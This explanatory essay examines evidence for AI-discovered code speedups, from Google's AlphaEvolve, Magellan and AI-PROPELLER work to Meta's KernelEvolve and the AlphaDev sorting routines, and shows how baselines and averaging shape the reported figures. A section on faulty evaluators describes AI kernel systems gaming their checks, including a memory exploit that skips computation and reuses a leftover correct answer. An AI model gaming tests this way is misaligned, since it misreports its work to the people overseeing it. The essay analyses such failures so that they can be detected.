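Engineers can measure a kernel's speed much more directly than the quality of a scheduling rule. They run the old and new versions on the same chip with the same inputs and compare the times. AI systems have produced many speedups measured this way, including in the code that trains Gemini and in the memory layout of Google Search's program. The timings can be very precise, but each applies only to the inputs, chip and baseline used, and some of the most impressive ones have turned out to be false.

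### Why tile sizes do not change the answer

A large part of AI training consists of multiplying matrices. Each entry of the product *C* = *AB* is a sum of products, taken along one row of *A* and one column of *B*:

*c*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*1</sub>*b*<sub>1*j*</sub> + *a*<sub>*i*2</sub>*b*<sub>2*j*</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*in*</sub>*b*<sub>*nj*</sub>

An accelerator chip has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a much larger, slower one farther away. The matrices don't fit in the fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into rectangular tiles, loads a few at a time, multiplies them and adds up the partial results. The width of the tiles doesn't change the total. A sum of six terms is split into two partial sums of three terms if the tiles are three wide, or three partial sums of two terms if they are two wide.

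The time can differ a lot, though. Suppose both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, and the kernel computes *C* in square tiles of width *T*. Each tile of *C* needs *T* rows of *A* and *T* columns of *B*, which is 2*nT* numbers, and there are (*n*/*T*)<sup>2</sup> tiles. The kernel therefore loads

2*n*<sup>3</sup>/*T*

numbers in total, so doubling the tile width halves the traffic. But larger tiles may not fit in the fast memory, and they can waste work at the edges. A matrix with 1,100 rows needs five tiles of 256 rows, which cover 1,280, so 14% of the work goes into padding. Nine tiles of 128 rows cover 1,152 and waste only 4.5%. The best choice depends on the shape of the matrices, on what else needs the fast memory at the time, and on details of the compiler.

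Novikov and colleagues conclude that a rule that only chooses tile sizes keeps the kernel correct by construction. This is true of the intended mathematical operation, but the computed numbers can still differ slightly, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on how the additions are grouped. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Differences in AI training are usually far smaller, and training tolerates them. The compiler also has to translate the kernel correctly for every tile size, and compilers have bugs, as Anthropic found in 2025.

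### What a 23% faster kernel saves

Before AlphaEvolve, Google's engineers chose tile sizes either by running a program that timed many sizes for each input shape, which interrupted researchers whenever a shape changed, or by writing a general rule by hand, which took months. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for one important matrix-multiplication kernel. It timed every candidate on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, instead of relying on a simulator.

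The input shapes came from the kernel's users, and Google held half of them back for testing. Novikov and colleagues report that the winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. Google has deployed the rule in production.

The two percentages are linked by the share of training time that the kernel took before the change. Call this share *f*. If "23% faster" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls to 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of what it was. The saving is 18.7% of the kernel's time, and

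*f* = 0.01/0.187 = 5.3%

If it means that the running time fell by 23%, then

*f* = 0.01/0.23 = 4.3%

The 1% is presumably rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, *f* could be between 2.2% and 8%. Any share in that range is plausible for a single kernel, so the two figures are at least consistent. They also limit further gains, because even a kernel that took no time would save only the share *f*.

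This calculation assumes that the 23% is an average over the kernel's total running time, but it could be a simple average over shapes. Suppose one shape accounts for 90% of the kernel's original time and now takes 5% less time, while another accounts for the other 10% and takes 41% less. The simple average is 23%, but the kernel's total time falls by only 8.6%, and *f* would have to be almost 12% to give the same 1%.

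Readers can't settle this, because Novikov and colleagues don't give the kernel's share of training time or explain how they averaged. They also don't state which Gemini model or TPU generation they used, how many shapes they collected, whether the 23% comes only from the held-out half, or whether any shape became slower. It is also unclear whether anyone measured the 1% directly. Google could have timed some training steps with each rule, or multiplied the kernel's gain by its share of training time. A direct measurement would be better evidence, because a chip often computes while exchanging data with other chips, and a faster kernel saves no time if the chip then has to wait for data.

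The held-out test may also have been easier than it sounds. Teams that train similar models tend to use similar shapes, so many shapes in the test half may have closely resembled shapes in the search half. The test is good evidence for the models Google was training at the time, but a new model design or a new chip would need a new test.

### Attention code and a chip circuit

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve edited the code itself, so a bad edit could give wrong answers. Novikov and colleagues started from FlashAttention, a standard fast implementation of attention, the operation a language model uses to work out how much each part of a text matters to each other part. The experiment used one configuration of a model that runs on GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator. AlphaEvolve edited an intermediate form of the program that the compiler had already optimized and that people normally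 read only for debugging. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

During the search, the evaluator compared each edited version with the original on random inputs. Such a test can miss serious faults. Attention turns scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on into weights with the formula

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

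Good softmax implementations first subtract the largest score from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged but keeps the numbers small enough to store. An edit that removed this subtraction to save time would still pass every random test if the test scores all lay between −10 and 10. It would fail on the first real text that produced a score of 89, because e<sup>89</sup> is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

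Google therefore had human experts examine the final version, and they confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs. Their method is not public, but this is a much stronger claim than passing random tests. However, there is no sign that Google deployed the code. Novikov and colleagues state that the tiling rule is in production, but for the attention code they mention only the potential to build such optimizations into compilers. The attention code should not count as a case of adoption, even though experts checked its correctness more closely than production use could have.

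AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for a TPU, removing bits that the circuit didn't need. Engineers describe circuits in Verilog, a language that synthesis tools translate into logic gates. As a hypothetical example of unneeded bits, the largest product of two 4-bit numbers is 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in 8 bits. If a designer provided 10 wires for the result, two of them would always carry a zero and could be removed.

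The TPU's designers validated the change, and Google integrated it into a chip that was still in development. They had good reason to be careful, because engineers can't revert a circuit after the chip is made. Small arithmetic circuits are unusually easy to check. A circuit with two 8-bit inputs has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so engineers can test them all. For larger circuits, they have tools that can prove two designs equivalent.

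Google's acceptance of the circuit is good evidence that it is correct, but weak evidence that it improved the chip. Novikov and colleagues disclose that the synthesis tools independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip may be no smaller than it would have been without AlphaEvolve. They argue that it is useful to make such a change early, in code that engineers can read, but don't report how much area or power it saved.

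### Compiler rules from Magellan

Google's researchers have also applied AlphaEvolve to compilers. A compiler makes many decisions that affect a program's speed or size but not its results, so they are fairly safe to hand to a search. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on inlining, which means replacing a function call with a copy of the function's code. LLVM checks whether an inlining step is legal before it applies the inlining rule, so a bad rule, like a bad scheduling rule, can be wasteful but can't break the program.

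The best rule found in a day and a half of searching made a Google search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. In later tests, it saved 5.75% to 5.95% on four monthly snapshots of the application and an average of 8.79% on more than ten other production programs.

Google already had a neural network for this task, which is a tougher baseline than LLVM's standard rule. The network cut code size by 8.52% on the same programs. If the standard rule produces 100 megabytes of code, the network produces 91.48 and AlphaEvolve's rule 91.21, a further reduction of only 0.3%. The network was about two years old, and nobody retrained it for the comparison. Another advantage of AlphaEvolve's rule is that engineers can read its 143 lines of ordinary C++.

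Speed was much harder to improve than size. In *Magellan*, a set of slides from an LLVM developers' meeting, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported a rule that left the Clang compiler 0.2% slower than LLVM's own rule did. The 2026 paper reports a gain of 0.61%. The researchers first searched with one Gemini model, whose best rule was still 2.4% slower than LLVM's, then continued from that rule with a newer model. The search also scored its rules on Clang, so the 0.61% probably includes some luck. The same paper's rule for register allocation, which decides which values a processor keeps in its fastest storage, was 0.15% worse than the human one.

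The slides call the size rule "production ready", which is a judgment about the code's quality. They also list products that use machine-learned inlining, including Chrome on mobile phones, but those products use the neural network. Neither the paper nor the slides report that Google or the LLVM project has adopted AlphaEvolve's rule.

### A code layout that helped Clang but not Search

A processor runs faster when the instructions it needs next are already in a small cache, so it helps to store pieces of code near each other if they often run together. Google's Propeller tool rearranges code this way after compilation, but mainly within each function. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find a rule that can also split functions into many pieces and mix pieces from different functions. In one example from Clang, two functions that often run together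 started out 24 megabytes apart. Propeller's normal method brought them within 25 kilobytes, and the new rule brought the relevant pieces within 0.2 kilobytes.

The researchers expected small gains, so they had to remove almost all the noise from their measurements. During the search, they locked the processor's frequency, switched off several features that make running times vary, and ran each candidate ten times. The times then varied by only 0.02% to 0.04% from run to run. If 0.04% is the standard deviation, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of

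0.04% × √(2/10) = 0.018%

If timings had varied by a more ordinary 1%, the test would have needed about 150 runs of each version for a gain of 0.23% to be twice its standard error. But production servers usually leave on the features that were turned off on this controlled machine, so a small gain might be larger or smaller there.

The search took 2.7 days and scored candidates by how fast Clang compiled 100 source modules. On a full build of about 3,000 modules, the rule made Clang 1.6% faster than the best existing method. It also did well on LevelDB and Redis, two database programs. But Mamatha Ananda and colleagues saw no gain when they applied the rule to Google Search.

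They then kept the code AlphaEvolve had written and used an automatic tuner to choose new values for its three numerical settings, this time with a test workload from Search.

| Setting | Existing method | Tuned on Clang | Tuned on Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence of blocks that the rule may split | 0 | 213 | 53 |
| Farthest forward jump considered, in bytes | 1,024 | 3,059 | 2,074 |
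| Farthest backward jump considered, in bytes | 680 | 1,159 | 1,423 |
| Gain on the program used for tuning | – | 1.6% | 0.23% |

The retuned version was 0.23% faster than the layout method Google had in production. This is about a seventh of the gain on Clang, but in a service that runs on 100,000 machines, it would save about 230 machines.

The rule passed when the workload grew from 100 modules to 3,000, and it passed on two unrelated programs, so an engineer relying on these held-out tests could reasonably have concluded that it worked in general. But the test on Search showed that the general idea and AlphaEvolve's code carried over, while the tuned settings did not. An outsider who reads only that an AI-designed layout made a large program 1.6% faster has little basis for predicting its effect on another program.

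Mamatha Ananda and colleagues also tested the cause of the gain, which few of these projects do. They regrouped the pieces of each function in the best layout for Clang, keeping their order within the function. The gain fell from 1.6% to about 0.3%, so roughly 80% of it came from mixing code across functions, as they had claimed. They don't report whether Google now uses the new layout to serve searches.

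### Meta's kernels and the choice of baseline

Meta provides the best-documented example outside Google of AI-written kernels in production. *KernelEvolve* (2026), by a Meta team, describes a system in which language models write kernels for the company's ad-ranking models, which run on Nvidia and AMD chips and on Meta's own MTIA accelerators. The system tries many versions of each kernel, measures them and feeds the results back to the language model. According to the team, the system runs continuously in production and writes kernels for hundreds of models.

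The team first tested correctness with 160 basic operations, such as addition and cosine, on three kinds of chip. All 480 combinations passed. A kernel passes if each output *x* is close enough to the output *y* of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models:

|*x* − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|

The tester chooses the tolerances *a* and *r*. The team set *a* to 0.0001 and *r* to 0.0005 in one of its later tests. If the right answer is 2, the kernel can be off by 0.0011, which is a sensible allowance for rounding. But if the right answer is 0.0001, a kernel that returns zero still passes. The 480 passes are good evidence only if the test outputs were not too small.

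The team shows the search in detail for six basic operations. Four ended up faster than PyTorch, but addition reached only 70% of PyTorch's speed.

The reported speedups of 1.25 to 17 times come from a different set of more specialized kernels. One of them performs a convolution, which slides a small pattern detector along a sequence of a user's actions. Meta's engineers compared it with PyTorch's ordinary one-dimensional routine and with a well-known trick that treats the sequence as a flat image in order to use the better-optimized two-dimensional routine. The table shows some of the results on an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A value below 1 means the new kernel was slower.

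| Batch × input channels × output channels × length | Speed relative to the ordinary routine | Speed relative to the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 96 × 96 × 200 (used in production) | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| 64 × 96 × 96 × 200 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| 32 × 64 × 64 × 512 | 2.19 | 1.41 |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1,024 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The same kernel is 2.3 times as fast or half as fast, depending on the shape and the baseline. The team had optimized it for the production shape and picked the last three shapes at random. The speedup also depends on the chip. For the production shape, the team's kernels beat the trick by a factor of 4.71 on Meta's newest accelerator but by only 1.06 on AMD's MI350. PyTorch's routines for Nvidia and AMD chips have had years of work, while software for Meta's own chips is less mature and easier to beat.

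The largest speedups tend to come from weak baselines. A kernel that converts user and item identifiers into table positions was 4.07 times as fast as PyTorch on an older Meta chip, which could not run some of the PyTorch operations and had to send them to a CPU. On the newer chip, with the same input, the kernel ran at 0.8 times PyTorch's speed. Another kernel, which shortens lists of past events, has a headline speedup of 9.8 times, measured when no list needs shortening. When lists need shortening, the speedup is 1.4 to 2 times for several features. With a single feature, the listed times are 0.148 milliseconds for PyTorch and 0.313 milliseconds for the new kernel, but the table lists a speedup of 1.0, perhaps because the system would go back to PyTorch.

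Meta can adopt such narrow kernels safely because its software checks the input's dimensions and uses PyTorch or the chipmaker's own routine when the new kernel would be slower. Similarly, the libc++ maintainers used AlphaDev's code only for the types and comparators that benefited. A company that controls its own inputs doesn't need a kernel that is fast on every input, so its adoption of a kernel is weak evidence of how that kernel would perform on other people's inputs.

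### Speedups that came from a faulty evaluator

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders who analyzed the kernels could not confirm the claimed speedups. By 24 February, the company had admitted that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels.

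Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a popular set of kernel-writing tasks, describes an exploit of this type. The evaluator runs the original code, which leaves the right answer in memory. The new kernel then allocates memory for its output, gets the same region and computes nothing. The evaluator reads the old answer, marks it correct and records a very short running time. An evolutionary search will keep such a kernel and build on it, because no kernel that does the computation can match its score.

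Sakana's researchers later studied the problem more systematically in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times, and a few of these can dominate an average. If five of 200 kernels have a false speedup of 80 times and the rest have no speedup, the average is almost 3.

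Other flaws did not involve memory. Some tasks had outputs so close to zero that errors fell within the tolerance, as in Meta's test. In others, the output barely changed with the input, so a kernel could skip most of the calculation. Some of the original programs were needlessly slow, so a correct kernel could be much faster without being good. Lange and colleagues responded with a stricter test that uses several input sizes and starting values and checks the calculations needed for training. In that test, their best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

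Would adoption have exposed the false speedups? It depends on the flaw.

| Flaw in the evaluation | What would happen in deployment |
|---|---|
| The kernel does nothing, and the right answer is left over in memory | The model's output would almost certainly be nonsense as soon as anyone used the kernel |
| The kernel works only for the tested sizes or weights | It would fail when a user changed the size or retrained the model |
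| The right outputs are so small that zero passes | The model might get slightly worse without anyone noticing |
| The original program was needlessly slow | The kernel would work, but a model with a sensible baseline would gain little or nothing |
| The code contains a new kernel but calls a standard library routine instead | The output would be right, and only a reviewer or a careful timing would reveal the substitution |

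The most useful single check is to run a complete model with the new kernel and with the old one, then compare the outputs and total running times. This would expose every flaw in the table except perhaps the third. If Google measured the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time directly, it would be more convincing than the 23% kernel speedup, because a false speedup can't shorten a training run that still produces a good model.

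Some false claims can be ruled out without a deployment test because they break physical limits. Adding two lists of a billion 32-bit numbers means reading 8 gigabytes and writing 4. A chip that can move 3 terabytes per second needs at least 4 milliseconds for this, so a kernel timed at 0.05 milliseconds has not done the full addition. Scaling Intelligence Lab now recommends this kind of check for performance claims.

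The tiling rule for Gemini was much less vulnerable to this kind of failure. AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, so no candidate could skip the multiplication. An AI system that writes the whole kernel can find more real improvements, but it also has more ways to score well without one. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which analyzed thousands of runs by agents based on three frontier models, still treats such reward hacking as a central failure mode of systems that repeatedly improve code.

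### Kernels tested in serving systems

By 2026, language models were much better at writing kernels, and researchers had begun to test whether good scores carry over to the software that serves AI models to users. *FastKernels* (May 2026) found that kernels with strong benchmark results routinely became slower or failed to fit when placed in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. The kernels' interfaces didn't match, or the kernels interfered with the compiler's other optimizations. Some kernels were accurate enough when tested alone but caused errors that appeared only in a full-sized model, where small rounding differences can add up over dozens of layers.

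*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (July 2026) took its test inputs from production, using records of a whole computing cluster to choose 30 operations and 440 input shapes and giving more weight to those that mattered most. It scored the kernels against the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, so a slow baseline could not inflate the results. Six leading coding agents reached at most about 10% of that maximum, mostly because they lacked specialized knowledge. The researchers then built an agent with access to expert advice and reference kernels, and in a case study its kernels matched or beat hand-tuned production kernels.

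A month later, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reported kernels for Nvidia's B200 that agents had written without any manual coding or tuning. One of them, which selects the most relevant items for a sparse form of attention, was 1,101 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The kernel from FlashInfer, an optimized library, was already 52 times as fast as PyTorch, so an engineer who used FlashInfer would get a 21-fold speedup, which is still very large.

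Comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware's theoretical maximum also gives some evidence of how close the kernel is to optimal, which adoption almost never does. If a kernel runs at 95% of the maximum, no other kernel for the same calculation can be more than about 5% faster on that chip. A kernel at 10% might not have room for a tenfold gain, because the maximum assumes that the chip's memory or arithmetic units are never idle, and some calculations can't keep them busy.

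## What outsiders found when they re-examined the sorting routines

The 2023 *Nature* paper on AlphaDev reports that the new routines made libc++'s sort function up to 70% faster on lists of five items and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000. Because the code is public, programmers and computer scientists could check these figures, the paper's explanation of them, and its claim to have found the shortest possible routine for three items. They found that the speedup was real but that most of it came from a known technique.

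### What the 70% and the 1.7% compare

Mankowitz and colleagues timed the whole sort function once with its old routines for three, four and five items, and once with the C++ translation of AlphaDev's routines. The old routines used jumps and had not changed in over a decade. The table shows some of the changes in running time from the paper's supplement.

| Processor | Data | 5 items | 16 items | 262,144 items |
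|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integers | −71% | −9.1% | −1.0% |
| Intel Skylake | 64-bit integers | −71% | −6.0% | −1.3% |
| Intel Skylake | Decimal numbers | −71% | +2.1% | +1.2% |
| Arm v8 | 32-bit integers | −61% | −4.6% | −1.7% |
| Arm v8 | 64-bit integers | −59% | −4.3% | −0.5% |
| Arm v8 | Decimal numbers | −59% | −3.8% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integers | −70% | −2.7% | Not significant |
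| AMD Zen 2 | 64-bit integers | −74% | −10.8% | −2.8% |
| AMD Zen 2 | Decimal numbers | −79% | −9.7% | −0.8% |

A 71% fall in running time makes the code more than three times as fast. The gain shrinks on longer lists because the new code does a smaller share of the sorting. In a list of 16 items it sorts only the first three, and in a very long list most of the time goes into splitting it into smaller ones.

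The 1.7% matches the Arm result for 32-bit integers. The average gain in the last column is about 0.9%, counting the insignificant result as zero. On Skylake, decimal numbers took longer to sort at five of the six list lengths from 16 items up. Effects this small are hard to distinguish from measurement noise. Even the times for lists of one item changed by between −7.4% and +4.0%, and Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the slowdowns at that length to noise.

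The paper compares instruction counts against a different baseline, human-written sorting networks (fixed sequences of conditional swaps) in branchless code. AlphaDev's routines are therefore slightly shorter than good branchless code and much faster than old code with jumps. A reader who confuses the two comparisons could easily conclude that having fewer instructions produced the 70% speedup.

The paper's main timings against branchless code are for routines that libc++ did not adopt. These routines sort lists of up to three, four or five items. They took 3.9%, 5.3% and 5.8% less time, respectively, than human-written versions that used the right sorting network for each length.

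### Why removing an instruction may save no time

Mankowitz and colleagues attributed the libc++ speedup to both the branchless code and the swap move, but did not measure how much each contributed. Danila Kutenin, who had worked on changing Google's sorting algorithm, had already judged the two very differently in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022). He wrote about AlphaDev's patch in the month that libc++ accepted it.

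Kutenin first counted the instructions in an ordinary branchless network. Each of the *N* items needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it again. Each of the *M* conditional swaps needs four: a move that saves a value, a comparison, and two conditional moves. The total is

2*N* + 4*M*

Sorting three items takes three swaps, or 18 instructions, and sorting five takes nine swaps, or 46 instructions. The swap move saves one instruction each time it applies, so the patch reduced these totals to 17 and 43. Kutenin did not expect the difference to show up in benchmarks and wrote that the 2–3% gain on integers came mostly from removing jumps.

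Kutenin gave no separate timings for the saved instructions, but the way a modern processor handles moves supports this view. A program can name only a small number of registers, the storage places inside the processor. The processor has many more physical registers and keeps a table of which one each name currently refers to. To copy `rax` to `rdi`, it can simply change the table, as in this example with made-up numbers:

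| | `rax` refers to | `rdi` refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | Register 12 | Register 40 |
| After the copy | Register 12 | Register 12 |
| After the program writes a new value to `rax` | Register 57 | Register 12 |

With register renaming, the processor handles a move without copying the value or using an arithmetic unit. It still has to fetch and decode the instruction, so a move can still take time. If a program sorts many short lists in a row and decoding is the bottleneck, removing one of 18 instructions could save up to 5.6% of the time, but it saves nothing if the processor is waiting for the result of a comparison anyway.

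By a rough calculation, the three removed moves could have contributed very little to the 70% improvement. For five 32-bit integers on Skylake, the time per item fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, saving about 24 nanoseconds for the whole list. Skylake can handle about four simple instructions per cycle, so at 3.5 gigahertz the three moves would take about 0.2 nanoseconds, less than 1% of the saving.

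Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, showed that a branchless sort of three items on Arm needs no moves between registers, because Arm's conditional instruction can write its result to a fresh register. The swap move has nothing to remove there, so it can't explain the speedup on Arm either, where the new code cut the time for sorting three items by about half.

Mankowitz and colleagues did have some evidence that shorter code is faster. They generated many correct branchless routines of different lengths and found that length correlated almost perfectly with running time (1.00 for three and four items and 0.98 for five). But the extra instructions in the longer routines may have included comparisons and conditional moves, which do occupy an arithmetic unit, so the correlation can't show how much time a plain move adds.

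### Timings against other branchless code

The libc++ review had compared AlphaDev's code only with code that used jumps. A month after the *Nature* paper came out, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) compared AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items with code that had no jumps. Neri wrote a straightforward C++ routine that compiled to 18 instructions and timed it against AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine on 32,768 randomly chosen orderings. AlphaDev's routine took between 1.06 and 1.29 times as long, depending on the processor and compiler. Neri thought someone had very likely written the faster routine before.

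Neri reported no error ranges, and in a later test AlphaDev's routine was slightly faster. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, generated 5,602 routines for sorting three items, all as short as AlphaDev's, and timed them along with AlphaDev's, Neri's and several of their own. They ran each routine alone on random lists of three, then built it into quicksort and merge sort, two standard methods for long lists, and sorted lists of up to 20,000 items.

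| Routine for three items | Instructions when run by itself | By itself (ms) | In quicksort (ms) | In merge sort (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand, with jumps | 23 | 27.7 | 829 | 1,362 |
| Written by hand, compiled without jumps | 18 | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
| AlphaDev's | 17 | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri's best in each test | 18 | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 17 | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
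| Slowest of the 5,602 | 17 | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |

The second and third rows nearly isolate the effect of the saved instruction. The hand-written branchless routine was 76% faster than the one with jumps and at least as fast as AlphaDev's. Inside the longer sorts, AlphaDev's routine was about 1% slower in one case and 2% faster in the other. So Kutenin's expectation held up well for three items, although Ullrich and Hack did not publish a similar breakdown for five.

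Length is a poor guide to speed, even among the shortest routines. In the last two rows, the slowest routine took almost twice as long as the fastest with the same number of instructions. The fastest time probably includes some luck, since it is the best of thousands, but choosing well among routines of equal length seems to matter more than removing one move instruction.

### How the routines did in other sorting programs

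A routine that is fast by itself may add little to a complete sorting program. Justine wrote a short quicksort that used AlphaDev's routines for its smallest lists. It sorted 255 megabytes per second, about 7% slower than the 275 it sorted without them. This result is weak evidence about libc++, because Justine's program used a simpler method for all other lists of up to 32 items. Only about 3% of the items in a long random list would have reached AlphaDev's code, so the slowdown probably came from a side effect, such as the extra test of each list's length.

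Justine also found that the routine printed in the paper turned (3, 1, 2) into (2, 1, 3), and concluded that it was only part of a sorting routine. This is true, because the routine assumes that the last two items are already in order. But the last two items of (3, 1, 2) are in order, and the operation described in the paper turns this input into (1, 2, 3). The translation into real assembly had most likely reversed a comparison, so the failed test was not evidence of a fault in AlphaDev's algorithm.

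*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested different combinations of the routines in quicksort. On random lists of 10,000 items, the routines for three to eight items together made quicksort about 1.25 times as fast, and the gain shrank on longer lists. The routines for three to five items, the lengths closest to what libc++ adopted, made a negligible difference on random lists of any size, though they made sorting 10,000 items that were already in order 1.5 times as fast.

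### Is 17 instructions the minimum?

The *Nature* paper stated its brute-force result as "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3". Neri disproved this by publishing two shorter programs.

The first program has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two items in order and checks whether the third is smaller than the second. If so, it swaps those two and repeats the first step. Reusing instructions shortens the program but doesn't always reduce the number the processor executes. It executes 10 instructions if the third item is already the largest and 20 if it isn't.

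Neri anticipated the objection that the *Nature* paper had meant only branchless programs. The second program has 15 instructions and no jumps. It makes all three comparisons, packs the answers into one number, and uses that number to look up each item's final position in a table. With the input (5, 1, 3), it goes like this:

| Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the second item less than the first? | Yes |
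| Is the third less than the second? | No |
| Is the third less than the first? | Yes |

For the answers yes, no, yes, the table puts the first item last, the second first, and the third in the middle, giving (1, 3, 5). By Ullrich and Hack's counts, this was the version of Neri's code that did best in their quicksort and merge sort tests, so it is a practical routine as well as a counterexample.

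AlphaDev could not have found either program under its rules for sorting three items. It worked with ordinary moves, comparisons and conditional moves, and could read each memory location only once. One of Neri's programs uses a loop, and the other uses arithmetic instructions and a table. The AlphaDev team does not appear to have published a reply.

Ullrich and Hack tested the narrower claim that 17 instructions is the minimum using the kinds AlphaDev used. They left out the six instructions that load and store the items, so AlphaDev's 17 became 11. Their program builds routines one instruction at a time and records what the registers would hold for each of the six possible orders of three different items. If two partial routines leave the same contents, it keeps only one. It also drops any routine that has lost an item or has too few instructions left to finish. The search found no routine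 shorter than 11 instructions and found 5,602 routines of that length. A general-purpose constraint solver found the same 5,602.

The paper argues that a routine that sorts these six orders will sort every input, but this argument can fail when values are tied. For example, a routine might copy *a* to an empty register if *a* is less than *b*, and copy *b* if *a* is greater. The register then holds the smaller value, but if the two are equal, it stays empty. The minimum of 11 still holds, because any routine that sorts every input must also sort these six orders. But some of the 5,602 routines might fail on ties, so a library maintainer should test the fastest one on all 13 orderings, including those with ties, before using it.

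For four items, a two-week search found no routine of 19 instructions, so the minimum is 20, or 28 with loads and stores. AlphaDev had only matched the best human version because no shorter routine was possible under these rules. Ullrich and Hack presented this result in March 2025, in a distinguished-papers session at a compiler conference. Nobody has proved a minimum for five items. Ullrich and Hack give the shortest length as about 33 without loads and stores, which corresponds to 43 with them, one more than AlphaDev's best.

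The minimum number of instructions changes again when other kinds are allowed. Many processors can compute the smaller or larger of two numbers in a single step. Using this ability, Ullrich and Hack needed only eight instructions to sort three items, and their routine took 4.57 milliseconds in a test where the best routine with conditional moves took 5.80. Mimicry AI's blog post *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* describes an approach that instead rearranges all the items at once, and reports 13–41% shorter running times for three items. In Ullrich and Hack's tests of single routines, Mimicry AI's code was slower than AlphaDev's for three items but faster for four.

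### How much was new

Most of the speedup came from an idea that was at least seven years old when libc++ accepted the patch. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had applied sorting networks to the short lists inside quicksort. It showed that the networks were significantly faster on modern processors, which can avoid jumps and execute several instructions at once, even though counting comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage.

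The swap move has a better claim to novelty. Ullrich and Hack note that ordinary compiler optimizations can't remove the instruction it eliminates, because doing so requires reasoning about which item is smallest. In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level* (2024), Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp also treat AlphaDev's routines as better than any previously known. None of these critics appears to have found an earlier use of the move.

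Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp then showed that all of AlphaDev's savings in these networks follow one pattern, although the *Nature* paper presents the swap move and a second "copy move", used for eight items, as separate discoveries. A conditional swap normally starts by saving a value in a spare register, but it can skip this step if an earlier swap has already left the right value there. For each swap in a network, they use a constraint solver to check whether the value is guaranteed to be there for every input. In one network for five items, the proof depends on five earlier swaps, which a person could easily miss. Their method works systematically on networks for up to 128 items, while AlphaDev stopped at eight.

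The routines were also easier to find than the original project suggested. On Google's specialized chips, AlphaDev took about six minutes to find a routine for sorting three items and 17.5 hours for five. Ullrich and Hack's fastest search took a tenth of a second for three items and 11 minutes for five on a notebook computer. However, they wrote their program specifically for sorting, and after AlphaDev had shown that shorter routines existed. Mankowitz and colleagues had themselves found that a random search could match AlphaDev's routines if it started from a nearly optimal program, while AlphaDev started from scratch.

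### Why accepting the code was still reasonable

The libc++ maintainers only had to decide whether the new code was better than their old routines, so the size of the speedup mattered more than its cause. They would have had little reason to prefer AlphaDev's routine to an 18-instruction network written by a person. But libc++ still had code with jumps seven years after Codish and colleagues published their results, and the AlphaDev team supplied the patch that replaced it.

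The incomplete explanation matters more to people who maintain other libraries. If their short sorts still use jumps, they could probably get most of the gain from a few lines of ordinary C++, as long as the compiler turns them into conditional moves. If their code is already branchless, Ullrich and Hack's results for three items suggest that switching to AlphaDev's routine would change the speed by only a percent or two, and could make it slightly slower.

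## Reverts, rewrites and faults found after adoption

In 2022, Google's engineers also offered libc++ a patch designed by people to speed up the sorting of long lists, whereas AlphaDev's routines sort short ones. Louis Dionne, who had the final word on AlphaDev's code, accepted this patch too. Less than five months later, he removed it from a version of the library that was already public, because it could make programs read memory outside their data.

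### A faster sort that passed the same review

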